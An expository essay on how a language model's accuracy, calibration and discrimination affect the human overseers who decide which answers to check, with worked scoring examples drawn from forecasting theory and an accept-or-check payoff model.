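# Is a weaker but well-calibrated model more useful to its overseers?

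## Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

When a language model's answers matter, a person, here called the overseer, usually accepts, checks or replaces them and is responsible for the result. Suppose an overseer has 100 answers, some of them wrong, and time to check 20. It helps to know roughly how many are wrong, since a batch with 2 errors and a batch with 40 call for different treatment, but it helps more to know which answers are doubtful, so the overseer can check those. The overseer also needs a believable estimate of the errors left in the other 80 to decide whether to release them unchecked.

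A reviewer with limited time can catch many more errors by checking answers in a good order. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave three small open models questions about company filings and calculated how many errors such a reviewer would catch. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got about 70% of its answers right. Checking a random fifth of its answers would catch a fifth of the errors. Checking the fifth that the model itself rated least likely to be true caught 37%, and checking the fifth that a separate classifier picked out from the model's internal activations caught 45%. In a batch of 100 answers with 30 errors, the three methods would find 6, 11, and 13 to 14 errors respectively.

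### What the terms mean

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right, and a weaker model is one that is less accurate on the task in question. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a perfectly calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. A model is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than its actual rate of correct answers, and underconfident if it is lower. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not that confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers.

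The study of calibration began with weather forecasts. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain. That is 53%, so those forecasts were slightly underconfident, which could not have been seen from any one of them alone.

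A model can have any one of the three properties without the others. The four invented models below have each answered 100 questions.

| Confidence the model states | Right answers | Accuracy | What it offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 90 of 100 | 90% | Accuracy only |
| Always 80% | 80 of 100 | 80% | Calibration, no discrimination |
| 99% or 90% | 48 of 50 at 99%; 2 of 50 at 90% | 50% | Discrimination only |
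| 90% or 30% | 54 of 60 at 90%; 16 of 40 at 30% | 70% | Some of each |

The always-80% model is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help overseers choose which answers to check. It states the same confidence for its 20 errors as for its 80 right answers, so 20 checks will find 4 errors on average, the same as checking 20 answers at random. Calibration also doesn't require accuracy. A model that always stated 30% confidence and was right 30 times in 100 would be just as well calibrated.

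In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) make the common argument that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable, because the one whose confidence tracks its correctness flags its errors. They attribute this to calibration, but flagging errors requires discrimination. Their own example of a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, so its confidence can't show which answers are wrong.

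The model that states either 99% or 90% confidence illustrates what calibration adds. Of its 50 answers at 90%, 48 are wrong. An overseer who knows to check those answers first will find an error almost every time, but one who takes "90%" at face value will accept them.

### Scoring a model's confidence

Three scores are commonly used. All three are calculated using only the confidence p for each answer, a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The example will be the model that states 90% or 30%.

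The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

The 54 right answers at 90% confidence contribute 0.01 each, and the 6 wrong ones contribute 0.81 each. At 30% confidence, the 16 right answers contribute 0.49 each, and the 24 wrong ones contribute 0.09 each. The total is 15.4, which averages to 0.154 over the 100 answers.

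Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after answers are sorted into groups, or bins, by confidence:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Of the 60 answers given with 90% confidence, 54 are correct, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. Of the 40 given with 30% confidence, 16 are correct, or 40%, a gap of 0.10. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04.

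AUROC is the chance that a random right answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) states it as a count over pairs, with ties worth half:

AUROC = (pairs in the correct order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

Pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. In 54 × 24 = 1,296 of them, the right answer has 90% confidence and the wrong one 30%. Another 708 are ties (54 × 6 at 90% and 16 × 24 at 30%). Counting each tie as half gives a score of (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or 0.786, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

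| Confidence the model states | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 90% | 0.180 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Always 80% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 99% or 90% | 50% | 0.409 | 0.445 | 0.960 |
| 90% or 30% | 70% | 0.154 | 0.040 | 0.786 |

A different model scores best in each column. Anyone who picks a model by a single score is assuming something about what the overseer needs, perhaps without noticing.

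The always-80% model has a perfect ECE of zero because the confidence it states on every answer equals its overall accuracy. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, note that a system guessing at random between two options with 50% confidence also has a perfect ECE. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. For example, if a model states 95% confidence on 50 answers and 65% on 50 others, and gets 40 right in each group, its ECE is 0.15 with ten bins. With two bins, both groups fall in the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE is zero.

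AUROC ignores the size of the numbers. The model that states 99% or 90% has the best AUROC in the table and would keep it if it stated 9% and 1% instead. The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination, and it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. ECE has no such guarantee. Yet the Brier score merges the two properties, and the models that score 0.160 and 0.154 are very different tools for someone choosing what to check. (The score splits into parts that separate them, as the theory of scoring rules shows.)

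A stronger model can look better calibrated than a weaker one merely because it makes fewer mistakes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that higher accuracy by itself improves both ECE and the Brier score. If two models give every answer 100% confidence, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 70%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, although they express identical confidence. One of their remedies for this is to compare the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong.

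Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. Recalibration replaces a model's stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level of confidence. For the model that states 99% or 90%, this changes those figures to 96% and 4% and lowers the Brier score from 0.409 to 0.038. The always-60% model becomes an always-90% model, which is better calibrated but still doesn't help overseers find the 10 errors. Recalibration requires past answers with known outcomes from cases like the new ones, which many overseers don't have.

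### Where the confidence comes from

A language model produces text rather than a probability like a weather forecaster's, but there are several ways to get a confidence estimate from it.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer. Because the product shrinks as an answer gets longer, researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6. For models that reason at length before answering, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) averages over only the tokens of the final answer. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read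 the probability of "True". This self-rating caught 37% of the errors in Wang's test.

Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write those words after that prompt, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average AUROC of the token score rose from 0.57 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for the models' stated confidence. Some companies also withhold these probabilities. *VERDI* (2026), a method for estimating the confidence of models that grade outputs, could not use them for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini.

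Overseers can ask any model to state its confidence as a number. Tian and colleagues found that the stated confidence of 2023 chat models was typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated by repeated sampling. But the wording of the request matters a great deal. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models for their confidence as a number, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, and found that the three measures barely correlated.

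The overseer's software can measure agreement between repeated samples without asking the model how confident it is. It puts the same question to the model, say, eight times and counts how often the same answer comes back. This requires eight extra answers per question and misses errors that the model makes every time. In Wang's test, 15 to 23% of the answers on which all eight samples agreed were wrong. Agreement can still be a better guide than stated confidence to what needs checking. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement had about twice the ECE of stated confidence, but it separated right from wrong answers much better and had a lower Brier score. Stated confidence had the lower ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy, much like that of the always-80% model.

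Finally, a model can decline to answer, which is a confidence signal with only two values. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and a pass scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − 2(1 − p), which is above zero only when p exceeds two thirds. When a model follows this rule, the overseer learns only which side of two thirds its estimate fell on. Refusals can also have causes other than doubt. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) counts answers withheld for safety along with those withheld for doubt. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for particular words from well-known books, and most of the refusals were about copyright. Training can also discourage useful refusals. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) finds that mainstream tests such as GPQA give no credit for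 "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score, and proposes stating the required confidence level in the test's instructions.

### What the overseer does with it

The simplest way for an overseer to use confidence is to set a threshold and accept any answer above it without checking. The outcome then depends on the actual confidence values. With a threshold of 75%, the overseer checks every answer from the always-60% model, although 90 of the 100 are right, and accepts every answer from the model that states 99% or 90%.

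Over-reliance is accepting a model's wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting its right ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the terms this way in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments. They distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude. People sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to stop checking, when other evidence shows the aid is wrong.

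Deferral means handing a case to a person instead of using the model's answer. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) contrasts it with arrangements in which a person always decides and the system only chooses what information to show. The overseer with 20 checks is closer to the second arrangement, since the overseer already has the model's answer. Human time is limited in both, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that the downside of one more deferral then depends on how busy the experts already are.

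Whether a weaker but well-calibrated model is more useful to its overseers depends on how much weaker it is, which cases it is calibrated on, and which decision they are using it to make.

Which model ends with more right answers depends on both the size of the accuracy gap and the number of checks. Assume that checking a wrong answer always finds and corrects the error. With 20 checks, the always-80% model ends with 84 right answers on average. The weaker model that states 90% or 30% ends with 82, because 12 of the 20 checks on its doubtful answers find a mistake. The two models tie at 25 checks, and with 40 the weaker model leads by 94 to 88. The always-60% model is badly underconfident but right 90 times in 100, and the weaker model needs 40 checks to match it and never gets ahead.

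A model can be well calibrated over a whole batch of questions but badly calibrated on part of it. The always-80% model might reach its 80 right answers by getting 48 of 50 routine questions right and 32 of 50 unusual ones. For an overseer who sees only the unusual questions, the model is overconfident, because its stated confidence is 80% but it is right 64% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed this kind of split in a study by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. It was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and word recall, and slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there.

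An overseer who will check nothing and must use every answer needs accuracy and little else. Choosing which answers to check requires discrimination, and deciding whether an answer is safe to leave unchecked requires calibration. Even a perfect ranking by doubt may not be the best order for checking. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated the review of 144 out of 720 answers, half of them wrong. Ranking by risk alone put almost the same number of wrong answers in front of the reviewer as ranking by risk, severity and ease of correction. But only about 43 of those wrong answers could be corrected from the available evidence under the first ranking, compared with 102 under the second. The errors were planted and fixed rules determined which were correctable, so the size of the difference may not carry over to human reviewers. Still, an overseer with 20 checks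 may do better to skip an answer they can't correct and check a less doubtful one they could correct with a quick look at the source.

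## Scoring rules: what calibration is worth to someone who acts on a probability

Very different models can have almost equal Brier scores, like the 0.160 and 0.154 above. Weather forecasters faced this problem decades ago, and the theory that grew out of it shows what calibration is worth to anyone who has to act on a stated probability.

### Taking the Brier score apart

Take all the answers to which a model gave the same confidence p, and let a be the share of them that are right. For each answer, the gap p − y is the sum of p − a, which is the same throughout the group, and a − y, which averages to zero over the group. Because of that zero, squaring the gap and averaging leaves only two terms:

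Average of (p − y)² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a)

The term (p − a)² is miscalibration. The term a(1 − a) is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which is zero if the answers are all right or all wrong and peaks at 0.25 if half are right. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) calls the average of this variance over all groups the refinement score.

If A is the model's accuracy over all N answers, the refinement score equals A(1 − A) minus the average of (a − A)². With n for the number of answers in a group, the full split is:

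Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

- Miscalibration = Σ (n/N) × (p − a)²
- Resolution = Σ (n/N) × (a − A)²
- Uncertainty = A(1 − A)

Resolution is the Brier score's own measure of discrimination. It is high when some levels of confidence go with much higher accuracy than others, and changing the numbers attached to those levels doesn't affect it. For the four invented models, the split looks like this (rounded):

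| Confidence the model states | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.180 |
| Always 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 99% or 90% | 0.370 | 0.212 | 0.250 | 0.409 |
| 90% or 30% | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.154 |

The uncertainty term differs from row to row because each model is forecasting a different event, namely whether its own answers are right. In a weather contest, the term is the same for everyone because all the forecasters are forecasting the same rain. The always-60% model has the lowest uncertainty because it is right 90 times in 100. Comparing Brier scores therefore rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

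Among calibrated models that state the same probability for every answer, the Brier score rewards greater accuracy only if the models are right more than half the time. A model that is right 10 times in 100 and always states 10% scores 0.09, the same as a model that is right 90 times in 100 and always states 90%. The overseer gets 10 usable answers from the first and 90 from the second.

One way around this is to ask both models the same yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities they give to "yes". Both models are then forecasting the same event, as most of the theory assumes.

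### When one calibrated forecaster beats another

Foster and Hart use an example to show how little calibration guarantees. Suppose it rains on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can follow the first forecaster, but learns from the second only that it rains on half of all days.

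Calibration doesn't require knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does, with a procedure that uses only past forecasts and outcomes. Sorting days by their chance of rain takes expertise. If rain nearly always lasts exactly two days, a forecaster who notices this can identify some days with a 90% chance of rain and others with a 10% chance. The variance within each group is then 0.09, compared with 0.25 for days with a 50% chance. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

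DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, made the comparison exact. Suppose Ann and Ben are both calibrated forecasters of the same event. Ann is at least as refined as Ben if someone who heard only her forecasts could add random noise to them and produce forecasts that behave statistically like his. Let v(x) be the share of days on which a forecaster says x. The noise is a set of probabilities h(y|x) of announcing y after hearing x, and it has to satisfy two conditions for every y:

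Σ h(y|x) × v_Ann(x) = v_Ben(y)

Σ h(y|x) × x × v_Ann(x) = y × v_Ben(y)

Both sums run over x. The first condition makes each forecast occur as often as it does in Ben's record, and the second keeps the noisy forecasts calibrated. The alternating forecaster is more refined than the one who always says 50%. Anyone can ignore the alternating forecasts and say 50%, but adding noise to a constant 50% cannot turn it into the right answer every day.

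Someone who can hear only one of them should choose Ann, whatever decision they face. DeGroot (1987) states this in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* without restricting the user's goals. It holds because a user could add the noise to Ann's forecasts and then achieve anything they could have achieved with Ben's. The more refined forecaster is roughly the sharper one, whose forecasts lie closer to 0% and 100%.

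Because the result is so strong, it leaves many pairs of forecasters unranked. Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100. Ann says 100% on 25 days and 20% on the other 75, and Ben says 70% on 50 days and 10% on the other 50. Both can be perfectly calibrated. A user who acts only when rain is at least 90% likely can use Ann's forecasts but never Ben's. A user who leaves something outdoors only when the chance of rain is below 15% can use Ben's but never Ann's.

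The result is also about choosing one forecaster, and a second can still add a lot of information. In DeGroot's example, two calibrated experts each say either 25% or 75%, and they are equally imprecise. But it rains on exactly the days when they agree, including those when both say 25%, so someone who hears both knows for certain whether it will rain.

None of this settles whether a calibrated weak forecaster is more useful than a miscalibrated strong one, because the ordering covers only forecasters whose probabilities the user can take at face value. The ordering is also hard to apply to two language models that each forecast their own correctness. Calibrated forecasters of the same event must have the same average forecast, which is how often the event happens, but two calibrated models with different accuracies will have different average confidence.

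Forecasts of solar flares provide a real contest of this kind. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared forecasts made a day ahead for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast was well calibrated but discriminated poorly. The one from Trinity College Dublin discriminated better but was badly calibrated. Since uncertainty minus resolution is what remains once miscalibration is gone, their figures also show how each would have scored after perfect recalibration:

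| Forecast | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | After perfect recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.211 | 0.184 | 0.176 |
| Dublin | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 0.159 |

At face value the calibrated forecast has the better Brier score, and after recalibration the other one does.

### How the answer depends on the threshold

The Brier score is the average loss across many hypothetical users, each of whom acts when the stated probability is above their own threshold θ. The thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A user loses 2θ by acting when the event doesn't happen, and 2(1 − θ) by failing to act when it does. If the forecast is p and the event doesn't happen, every user with a threshold below p has acted needlessly. Integrating 2θ from 0 to p gives p², which is the Brier score for that forecast. If the event does happen, every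 user with a threshold above p has failed to act, and integrating 2(1 − θ) from p to 1 gives the Brier score of (1 − p)².

For an overseer, the event is that the answer is right, and acting means accepting it unchecked. A 95% threshold suits an overseer for whom accepting a wrong answer is 19 times as bad as checking a right one. The Brier score gives that threshold the same weight as 5% or 50%, although a real overseer may use only one threshold.

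Which solar flare forecast is more useful depends on the user's threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the Dublin forecast led to smaller losses for users with thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean forecast to smaller losses above 50%. The ranking can also depend on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes errors near 0 and 100% much more heavily. It ranks Dublin ahead because the Korean forecast was certain and wrong at least once, which makes its average score infinite.

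Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, found a similar reversal using simulated forecasters with faults they chose. The true chances ranged from 0 to 50%. One forecaster, Under, always stated half the true chance, so it ranked the cases perfectly but was badly miscalibrated. Another, Jitter, stated the true chance plus random noise, so it was reasonably calibrated but worse at discrimination. Under had the slightly better Brier score, 0.106 against 0.108, but a user who acts when the stated chance exceeds about 20% would do better with Jitter. Under states more than 20% only when the true chance is above 40%, so this user would fail to act in all the cases between 20 and 40%. The understatement wouldn't harm a user with a 60% threshold, because the true chance never exceeded 50%.

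The same researchers, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, found a narrower version of this in the bureau's real thunderstorm forecasts. Meteorologists edited an automated forecast and often capped the probability just below 30% to stay consistent with a separate outlook. The edited forecasts matched or beat the automated ones at most thresholds but were worse for users with thresholds between 22% and 29%.

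*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. An overseer who knows their threshold should therefore compare models at that threshold, as the worked example of accepting or checking does.

### What it costs to take a number at face value

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, ask how much a user loses by trusting a miscalibrated forecast. In their example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days, and it rains on 20% of them. On the other half, the forecast is 60%, and it rains on 80% of them. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% loses nothing by trusting it, because the stated and true chances are always on the same side of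 50%.

A user with a higher threshold does lose. Suppose carrying the umbrella is a loss of 0.7 and getting wet is a loss of 1, so carrying it makes sense only when the chance of rain is above 70%. On days with a 60% forecast, this user leaves it at home and loses 0.8 on average, rather than the 0.7 they would lose by carrying it. The extra loss is 0.1 on half the days, or an average of 0.05 per day.

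Hu and Wu define the Calibration Decision Loss as the largest such loss across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that it is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice the error itself. With an error of 0.2, the worst-affected user therefore loses between 0.04 and 0.4. No user can lose much when the calibration error is very small, though a particular user may lose nothing even when it is large.

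The loss can also be understood as swap regret, which is how much better someone would have done, looking back, by consistently replacing one choice with another. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) lets the replacement depend on the stated number, as in "whenever the forecast was 60%, take the umbrella". The best replacement is the action that suits the true frequency behind each number, and a user with recalibrated forecasts would choose that action anyway. So a user who takes the numbers at face value loses exactly as much as they would gain from recalibration.

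Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove this for every decision problem. Scoring a forecast by the result of acting on it always gives a proper scoring rule, and that rule splits into miscalibration and refinement just as the Brier score does. The user's regret is the miscalibration part. For any one user, then:

Payoff at face value = payoff after recalibration − regret

If the weaker model is calibrated, its regret is zero, so it is the better choice for this user when the stronger model's regret is larger than the lead the stronger model would have after recalibration.

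The regret can be large even when forecasts are very close to calibrated. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecaster who says 50.01% on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. Moving every forecast by 0.01 percentage points, to 50%, would make the forecaster calibrated. But a user who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% carries it on every dry day and gets wet on every rainy one. Recalibration would make the forecasts perfect by replacing 50.01% with 0% and 49.99% with 100%.

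### Whether overseers can repair the confidence

The main argument for choosing the stronger model is that its miscalibration can be fixed later. Recalibration lowers the Brier score by exactly the miscalibration term and leaves the refinement term unchanged. Foster and Hart show in *Calibeating* that this doesn't require hindsight. If the user replaces each forecast with the average outcome on earlier occasions that had the same forecast, the long-run improvement is just as large, even if the outcomes follow no stable pattern.

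Nothing similar works for resolution. If a model gives the same confidence to right and wrong answers, relabelling can only give them another shared number. An overseer with plenty of checked answers should therefore compare models after recalibration, which in the solar flare case means choosing Dublin. (Even then the choice may depend on the user. Foster and Hart give an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose refinement scores rank them one way under the Brier score and the other way under a different proper scoring rule.)

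This is an argument for resolution, which a more accurate model doesn't always have. The always-60% model has none, before or after recalibration. The information that would separate right answers from wrong ones sometimes exists elsewhere, as Wang found in a model's internal activations, but extracting it requires a new signal and more work than making a table of corrected percentages.

#### Too few labelled answers

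Recalibration is limited by the past cases it uses. If the true accuracy at some level of confidence is 80%, an estimate from ten labelled answers has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Using an accuracy estimated from n answers instead of the true accuracy a adds about a(1 − a)/n to the Brier score on new answers.

By a rough calculation, the recalibrated Dublin flare forecast would score about 0.175 with ten past cases behind each stated level, still better than the Korean forecast's 0.184. With five cases per level, it would score about 0.191, which is worse. The two would be about equal at six or seven cases per level, so the weaker, calibrated forecast is the better choice for someone with less history than that. Recalibrating a very accurate model is harder because its overseer has few errors to learn from. A model that is right 98% of the time makes only two in every 100 labelled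 answers.

Even finding out whether a model needs repair is hard with few labels. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. No two forecasts in a sample are the same, so someone looking back could "correct" each one to its actual outcome, and the measured Calibration Decision Loss would be at least 1/9 however large the sample. The remedy is to round the forecasts into groups and act on the rounded numbers. With the best earlier measure, a version of expected calibration error, halving the measurement error took about eight times as many labelled cases. The paper's own measure comes close to the best possible rate.

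#### A change in the kind of case

A correction learned on one kind of case can do harm on another. Suppose a model states 60% on routine contracts and is right 90% of the time, so its overseer learns to read 60% as 90%. If the model then states 60% on a new type of contract and is right 60% of the time, the overseer will still read it as 90% and be seriously overconfident. Foster and Hart's running average would eventually adjust, but only if someone keeps finding out which answers were right.

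A weaker model that came with good calibration has the same problem, because the evidence for its calibration also comes from earlier cases. Theory can't settle which of the two holds up better, and how well confidence training carries over to new subjects in language models has to be measured.

#### Errors that cancel within a group

Calibration is a property of averages, so it can hide opposite errors. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated model that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a group of patients. Sixty percent of them do have cancer, but the group might consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which only 20% do. The resulting loss is called grouping loss.

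The subgroups must be equally large for the average to be 60%. The variance within the whole group is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Grouping loss, the squared distance of each subgroup's true risk from 60%, accounts for 0.16 of this. The other 0.08 is chance variation that remains even when a patient's subgroup is known. Recalibration removes neither part, since 60% is already the right average.

*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche 2021) describes grouping loss as the gap between the information available and the information the model's score used. It is therefore a problem for both the stronger model and the weaker, well-calibrated one. A weak model may have a great deal of grouping loss even if its calibration is perfect. The always-80% model, which did better on routine questions than on unusual ones, is an example.

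Language models also have this problem. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found substantial grouping loss in the models of that time, whether the researchers defined the groups or derived them from the data. The models were overconfident overall, but at the same stated confidence, some groups of answers were further off than others. An overseer who can tell the groups apart can recalibrate each one separately, but splitting the labelled answers this way again leaves too few in each group.

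An overseer can estimate in advance whether recalibration will be enough. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) splits a user's regret into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to grouping loss, and shows how to estimate or bound each from data. If most of the regret comes from miscalibration, the overseer can keep the stronger model and correct its probabilities. If most of it comes from grouping loss, the model needs further training, and correcting the probabilities alone will leave the overseer accepting many of the same wrong answers.

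## A model of the decision to accept or check, with a worked example

The value of calibration depends on what an overseer gains from a right answer, loses from a wrong one and spends on doing the work themselves. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) assigned numbers to all three in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* They answered the title's question with "No" in the preprint and "not necessarily" in the published version.

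### The payoffs and the threshold

For each case, the overseer can accept the model's answer or check it. Checking here means ignoring the answer and solving the whole case themselves.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

A wrong answer costs β, which is at least 1, and solving a case costs λ in time and effort. An overseer who solves a case gets it right with probability a. If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, the two options are worth, on average:

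Accept: p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

Solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when (1 + β)p ≥ (1 + β)a − λ, which gives the threshold:

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

The threshold is the overseer's own accuracy minus an allowance for the effort saved by not checking. The allowance shrinks as mistakes become more harmful. The overseer therefore never requires a model to be more accurate than they are. Doctors have long used similar thresholds. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer on when to treat a patient.

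The overseer can't see p, only the confidence the model states. Bansal and colleagues assume that the overseer takes the stated figure for p.

### Two models and 100 cases

Suppose the overseer is right 90% of the time, solving a case subtracts 0.5 from the overseer's total, and a wrong answer subtracts 4. The threshold is 0.9 − 0.5/5, or 80%. Accepting an answer is worth 5p − 4. Solving a case is worth 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0, so an overseer with no model ends with 0.

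Two invented models, W (weaker) and S (stronger), each answer 100 cases, half easier and half harder. W is right on 95% of the easier cases and 65% of the harder ones, and its stated confidence matches those figures. S is right on 97% and 73%, which gives it an overall accuracy of 85% against W's 80%, but its stated confidence is 99% and 95%. The table also shows S after recalibration, and a version of S whose stated confidence is too low.

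| Model | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | What the overseer accepts | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 95% and 65% | 95% and 65% | Easier half | 37.5 |
| S, overconfident | 99% and 95% | 97% and 73% | Everything | 25 |
| S, recalibrated | 97% and 73% | 97% and 73% | Easier half | 42.5 |
| S, underconfident | 78% and 55% | 97% and 73% | Nothing | 0 |

The overseer gets more value from W than from the overconfident S, although S is more accurate on every kind of case. The difference comes from the 50 harder cases, where each of S's answers is worth −0.35 when accepted. The overseer would have got 0 by solving each case instead, so accepting S's answers loses 17.5 in total.

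The usual scores don't show this. W and the overconfident S have the same Brier score, 0.1375, and almost the same AUROC, 0.734 and 0.735. Expected calibration error is lower for W, at 0 compared with 0.12 for S, but it would also be lower for W if S were right 99% of the time and stated 100%.

If the overseer always accepts an overconfident model's answers, this yields 100 × (5A − 4), where A is the model's accuracy. The model needs an accuracy of 87.5% to match W's 37.5, so in this example W's calibration makes up for an accuracy gap of up to 7.5 percentage points.

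The underconfident S is the least useful of the four. Both of its stated confidence levels fall below 80%, so the overseer solves all 100 cases and is no better off than without a model. This happens even though it separates its good answers from its bad ones as well as the other versions of S do, and its Brier score of 0.147 is only slightly worse than W's. The overseer loses 42.5 when S understates its confidence, compared with 17.5 when S overstates it.

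As in the umbrella example, the result depends on which side of the threshold the stated figure falls. If S had stated 81% and 55%, it would still have been underconfident by 16 and 18 percentage points, but its overseer would have earned the full 42.5. In the general formula given by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, the loss per case is zero unless the stated confidence leads to the wrong choice, in which case it is the stakes (here 1 + β) multiplied by the distance between the true accuracy and the threshold.

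The recalibrated 42.5 is the most that any use of S's stated confidence alone can yield. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also show that moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating, as long as higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. An overseer could accept only answers with stated confidence above 97% from the overconfident S, and any answer above 70% from the underconfident S. Setting either threshold requires the same checked answers as recalibration.

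### Why the worse direction of error depends on the stakes

Now suppose a wrong answer is worth −19. Accepting an answer is then worth 20p − 19, and solving a case is worth −1.5, because the overseer still gets one case in ten wrong. The threshold rises to 0.9 − 0.5/20, or 87.5%.

| Model | Payoff when a mistake costs 4 | Payoff when a mistake costs 19 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 37.5 | −75 |
| S, overconfident | 25 | −200 |
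| S, recalibrated | 42.5 | −55 |
| S, underconfident | 0 | −150 |
| No model | 0 | −150 |

Overconfidence is now the more expensive fault. It costs the overseer 145 compared with the recalibrated S, and underconfidence costs 95.

The reason is that the overseer accepts everything from the overconfident S and nothing from the underconfident one. Choosing between them is the same as choosing between S's answers and one's own work on the whole batch, and that depends only on whether S's overall accuracy is above the threshold:

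Accept everything − solve everything = 100 × (1 + β) × (0.85 − threshold)

Accepting everything is better by 25 with a threshold of 80% and worse by 50 with a threshold of 87.5%. The two faults are equally bad at a threshold of 85%, which corresponds to a loss of 9 per mistake. As the loss per mistake grows, the effort saved by accepting matters less, and the difference between S's 85% and the overseer's own 90% matters more.

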